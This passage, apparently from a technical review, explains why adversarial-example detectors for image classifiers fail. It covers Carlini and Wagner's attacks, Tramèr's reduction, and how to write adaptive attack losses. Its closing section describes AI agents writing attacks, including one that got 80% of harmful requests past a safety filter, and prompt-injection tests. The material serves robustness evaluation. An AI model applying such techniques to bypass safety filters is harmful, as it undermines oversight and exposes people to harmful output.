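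Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors on MNIST and CIFAR-10 against the non-adaptive, intermediate and white-box attackers described earlier. The non-adaptive attacker was enough to show that six of them were much weaker than their inventors believed. One detector, which uses a classifier's hidden layers as input, caught 99% of images from FGSM and another simple attack. Against Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack, it caught 81% of the attacked images and wrongly flagged 28% of natural ones. Another detector compares sets of images to test whether they come from the same source. It could not distinguish 100 attacked digits from natural ones, and on CIFAR-10 it failed even with 10,000 images.

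The attacker with full knowledge evaded all ten. Five detectors did not force the attacker to make larger changes at all, three did so slightly, and two had a real effect only on simple datasets. These are the average ℓ2 changes for three of the detectors:

| Detector | Dataset | Change needed without the detector | Change needed to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
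| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network that reads hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |

The first two detectors had caught about 98% of the attacks that were not designed to evade them. Not knowing the trained parameters hardly hindered the attacker either. Against the classifier with the extra class, an attacker using a substitute model succeeded 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

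To evade a separate detector, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier into one function with an additional class. If the classifier has K classes with logits z₁ to z_K, and D(x) is a raw detector score that is positive for suspected attacks, the merged function is

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} z_i(x) & \text{for } i \le K \\ (1 + D(x))\,\max_j z_j(x) & \text{for } i = K+1 \end{cases}$$

Suppose the largest logit is 10. If D is 0.3, the additional class has a logit of 13, which is now the largest, so the image is flagged. If D is −0.2, the additional class has a logit of 8, and the classifier's prediction stands. An ordinary targeted attack on G therefore has to fool the classifier and evade the detector at once. The function also stays on roughly the same scale as the logits. Carlini and Wagner found that this matters a great deal, because an attack with a badly scaled loss can make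 a weak detector look strong.

Some apparent signs of an attack were artifacts of the dataset. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that adversarial digits put more weight than natural ones on the least important principal components. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of MNIST images, where natural pixels are almost always exactly black and attacks leave small nonzero values. They found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10. Kernel density, which measures how common an image's features are in the training data, also worked only on digits. Evading it on MNIST raised the average change to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to start noticing. On CIFAR-10, 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than their originals, even though the attack was not designed to evade the detector.

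Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic properties separate adversarial examples from natural images. The ten detectors that failed had learned features specific to particular attacks. Their failures do not prove that other detectors will also fail, and settling that question requires a more general argument.

### Turning a detector into a classifier

Tramèr's argument starts from a strict definition of a robust detector. For a natural image x with true label y, a detector is robust on x within distance ε if it accepts x and labels it y, and if it either rejects or correctly labels every image within ε of x. The first condition rules out a detector that rejects everything.

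Now suppose that an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, producing x̂. A classifier with no option to reject can recover the label as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts the image, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that it accepts.
3. Return the label of that image. If there is no such image, return a random label.

There is always an image for the search to find, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. The search may find a different image, x′, but x′ is within ε/2 of x̂, which is within ε/2 of x, so x′ is at most ε from x. The detector is robust up to that distance, so any image it accepts there has the label y, and the classifier doesn't need to recover x itself.

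With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each pixel value by up to 4 levels. If the attacker raises a pixel from 100 to 104, the search covers values from 100 to 108, which include the original value and are all within 8 of it. If the detector is robust at 8/255 on 90% of test images, this classifier is therefore correct on at least 90% of them under any attack of up to 4/255.

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111. The receiver can detect up to two flipped bits, because it takes three to turn one valid message into the other. It can correct only one, by choosing the nearest valid message. Correction tolerates half as many flips as detection, and likewise, for images, it tolerates perturbations half as large.

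The argument also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust within 4/255 can be turned into a detector that rejects any image with a differently labelled image within 4/255 of it. If an attacker moves a natural image by up to 8/255 and the detector accepts the result, the image halfway between the two is within 4/255 of both. The classifier labels this midpoint correctly because it is robust, and it gives the attacked image the same label because otherwise the detector would have rejected it. The accepted label is therefore correct. The drawback is that the detector also rejects natural images close to a decision boundary. The consistency check that Chen and colleagues added to adversarial training, described earlier, is a practical approximation of this idea.

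So if computing time is ignored, detection is easier than classification, but only by a factor of two in the size of the attack. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this well. Tramèr cites a classifier with a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at 4/255 and a detector with a guaranteed accuracy of 37% at 8/255. The figures are 33% for a classifier at 8/255 and 32% for a detector at 16/255.

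### Checking published claims

Researchers have studied robust classifiers for long enough to know roughly what is achievable, so they can use the reduction to judge a new detector. For example, a detector with 90% robust accuracy at 8/255 implies a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255, but the best CIFAR-10 classifier trained without extra data had about 79% at the time of Tramèr's paper.

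Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he added up the false alarms, the missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary mistakes, and subtracted the total from 100%. One detector, for instance, had a false alarm rate of 20%, missed 19% of attacks and misclassified 5% of natural images, which leaves at least 56%. These are the results for five detectors discussed earlier:

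| Detector | Dataset and attack size | Robust accuracy implied by its results | Best classifier at half the attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and Gimpel, early methods | ImageNet, 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Lee and colleagues, Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues, feature squeezing | ImageNet, ℓ2 change of 1.0 | 67% | 54% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 change of 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
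| Roth and colleagues, noise test | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |

For 12 of the 14 detectors, the results implied a more robust classifier than any that existed, but none of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Either the researchers had made one without noticing, or they had tested their detectors with attacks that were too weak. Later attacks on several of the detectors support the second explanation.

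The noise test of Roth and colleagues is one of the two exceptions, presumably because its reported figure comes from their own adaptive attack. Logit mimicry and a similar attack later defeated the test almost completely, even though its implied accuracy is unremarkable. Checking the implied accuracy can therefore expose an implausible result, but passing that check is not evidence that a detector works.

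Some of the 14 inventors could fairly object that they tested only fixed attacks and never claimed more. Tramèr treats such results as estimates of the worst case, as readers often do. If the only claim is that a detector catches FGSM images, the theorem does not contradict it.

The reduction also helps explain why a threshold on the softmax output adds so little protection. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network has almost no resistance to PGD. If an MSP threshold made it robust at 8/255, the network and threshold together would yield a classifier robust at 4/255, even though the network was not trained for robustness. It is more plausible that most of the protection has to come from the classifier, as it did with adversarial training.

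### Limits of the reduction

The full search is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by up to 4 levels in either direction gives up to nine options per value, so the number of candidate images has more than 2,900 digits. A faster gradient-based search may miss the images that the detector accepts. If it finds an accepted image with the wrong label, that image disproves the detector's robustness, so running the search amounts to an adaptive attack.

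The theorem therefore does not rule out a strong detector, and such a detector would not give us a practical classifier. The theorem makes a strong detector surprising only if extra computing time does not make classifiers much more robust. Tramèr accepts that nobody knows this for certain. His main evidence is that adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fails on new ones, which suggests that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computation does. The constructed classifier also uses its unlimited computation only after training, when it probably helps less. This is reasonable evidence about the methods of 2022, but it does not settle what other methods could do.

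The definition also concerns worst cases, so a detector can stop most real attackers and still be far from robust on any image. The theorem does not measure how useful such a detector is. It also does not cover attacks whose size is not a proper distance, such as a sticker placed on part of an image, because the proof relies on two small steps adding up to one of at most double the size.

The theorem also doesn't cover OOD inputs. Its construction relies on an original image that the detector accepts and labels correctly, but an OOD input has no correct label for the search to recover. MSP and energy can therefore detect unfamiliar photographs reasonably well, and this implies nothing about robust classification.

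### What a convincing test needs

Since a plausible figure proves little, the case for a detector rests on how hard somebody has tried to evade it. A suitable attack on a softmax detector minimises one loss that covers both aims. If the detector flags inputs whose suspicion score S exceeds τ, and the attacker wants the label t, the loss could be

$$\max\left(\max_{i\neq t} z_i - z_t,\,-\kappa\right) + \lambda\,\max\left(S(x')-\tau,\,0\right)$$

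Each part of the loss stops falling once the attacker has achieved that part's aim. Carlini and Wagner used a similar loss against kernel density detection. They first fooled the classifier, then started from that image and reduced the detector's score. This order also suits softmax scores, since penalizing them from the start can keep the label from changing. A tester should try many values of λ, because a poor choice made even the successful attack on TriScore look weak.

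For steps without a useful gradient, such as JPEG compression, the attack should use the real step to compute the output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Even without such a step, the softmax can make the gradient too small to be useful. The derivative of a probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0001 at p = 0.9999. An attack that follows the gradient of a very confident classifier's probabilities may hardly move, so it should use logits or log probabilities instead. If a single step along the gradient does not improve the loss, or if the attack still fails with an enormous budget, the attack is probably faulty.

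If the detector is randomized, the attack should average its loss over many random draws, as Carlini and Wagner did to defeat detection based on dropout variance. The tester should measure the attack's success on new draws.

When testing the detector, the attacker should try to move its score in both directions, to get attacked images accepted and natural ones rejected. If the detector flags scores at both ends of the range, the attacker should be allowed to aim for the middle. If the attack must produce a wrong label, the attacker should target each wrong class separately. Later attacks exposed weaknesses in confidence-calibrated training this way.

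Papers should report how often the attack worked as well as how often the detector caught it, because a low AUROC may mostly reflect failed attacks, as in Kalita and Singh's test. Tramèr recommends a single measure that counts every kind of failure. Suppose a system misclassifies 50 of 1,000 natural images and rejects another 10, and an attacker can alter 340 of the remaining 940 so that the system accepts and misclassifies them. The robust accuracy with detection is then 60%, which cannot be calculated from an AUROC.

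Carlini and Wagner also ask researchers to report the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, test on more than MNIST, and release their code. Seven of the ten detectors they attacked had no public code, so they had to rebuild those seven first.

### Attacks written by AI systems

Designing an attack for each new detector takes skilled work, which is one reason so many detectors were published without a serious test. AI agents have begun to do this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can break 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. 51 came from research code and 24 from a teaching course that presents known defences in clean, simple form. The agent receives the code and 1,000 images, and succeeds if it reduces the defence's accuracy below half its usual level. The perturbation budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

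The agent first runs the defence, then makes it differentiable, tries FGSM, and extends the attack to PGD. In the first version of the study, from March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on research code. It got 31 of the 51 defences running correctly and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 and PGD on 11, a success rate of about 21%. Some of the model's gradients were useless. In one case, it replaced a difficult operation with a made-up gradient that added up the input pixels. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of TensorFlow.

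The July 2025 conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the teaching ones, while a combination of agents broke 37% and 87%. Agents have improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what current agents can do.

The 63% that survived were not necessarily robust. In the March tests, the best model failed on 20 of the 51 defences before it got them running. These failures reflect the state of the code rather than the strength of the defences. A successful attack is stronger evidence, but the benchmark's designers caution that some of their implementations were simplified or poorly tuned, so breaking one does not conclusively refute the original method.

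In more recent work, AI agents invent general attack algorithms. In *Claudini* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 started with 33 published attacks on language models, proposed new ones, ran them and built on the results. Its best algorithm got 80% of a set of harmful requests past an OpenAI safety filter, compared with 48% for the best earlier method. Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known attacks, and the agent did much worse without the library of earlier methods. *Claudini* argues that any new defence should, at a minimum, be tested against such an automated search. This seems reasonable for softmax detectors, since the attacks that defeated them also consist largely of known parts: PGD, a better loss and a well-chosen weight.

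*AutoDojo* (2026) tests ten defences against prompt injection, in which text that an AI agent reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker. A language model adapts the injected text to each defence, using few queries. Several defences still gave some protection, especially those built into the system around the model rather than into its prompt or an input filter. The attacks worked considerably better when the user's request was vague.
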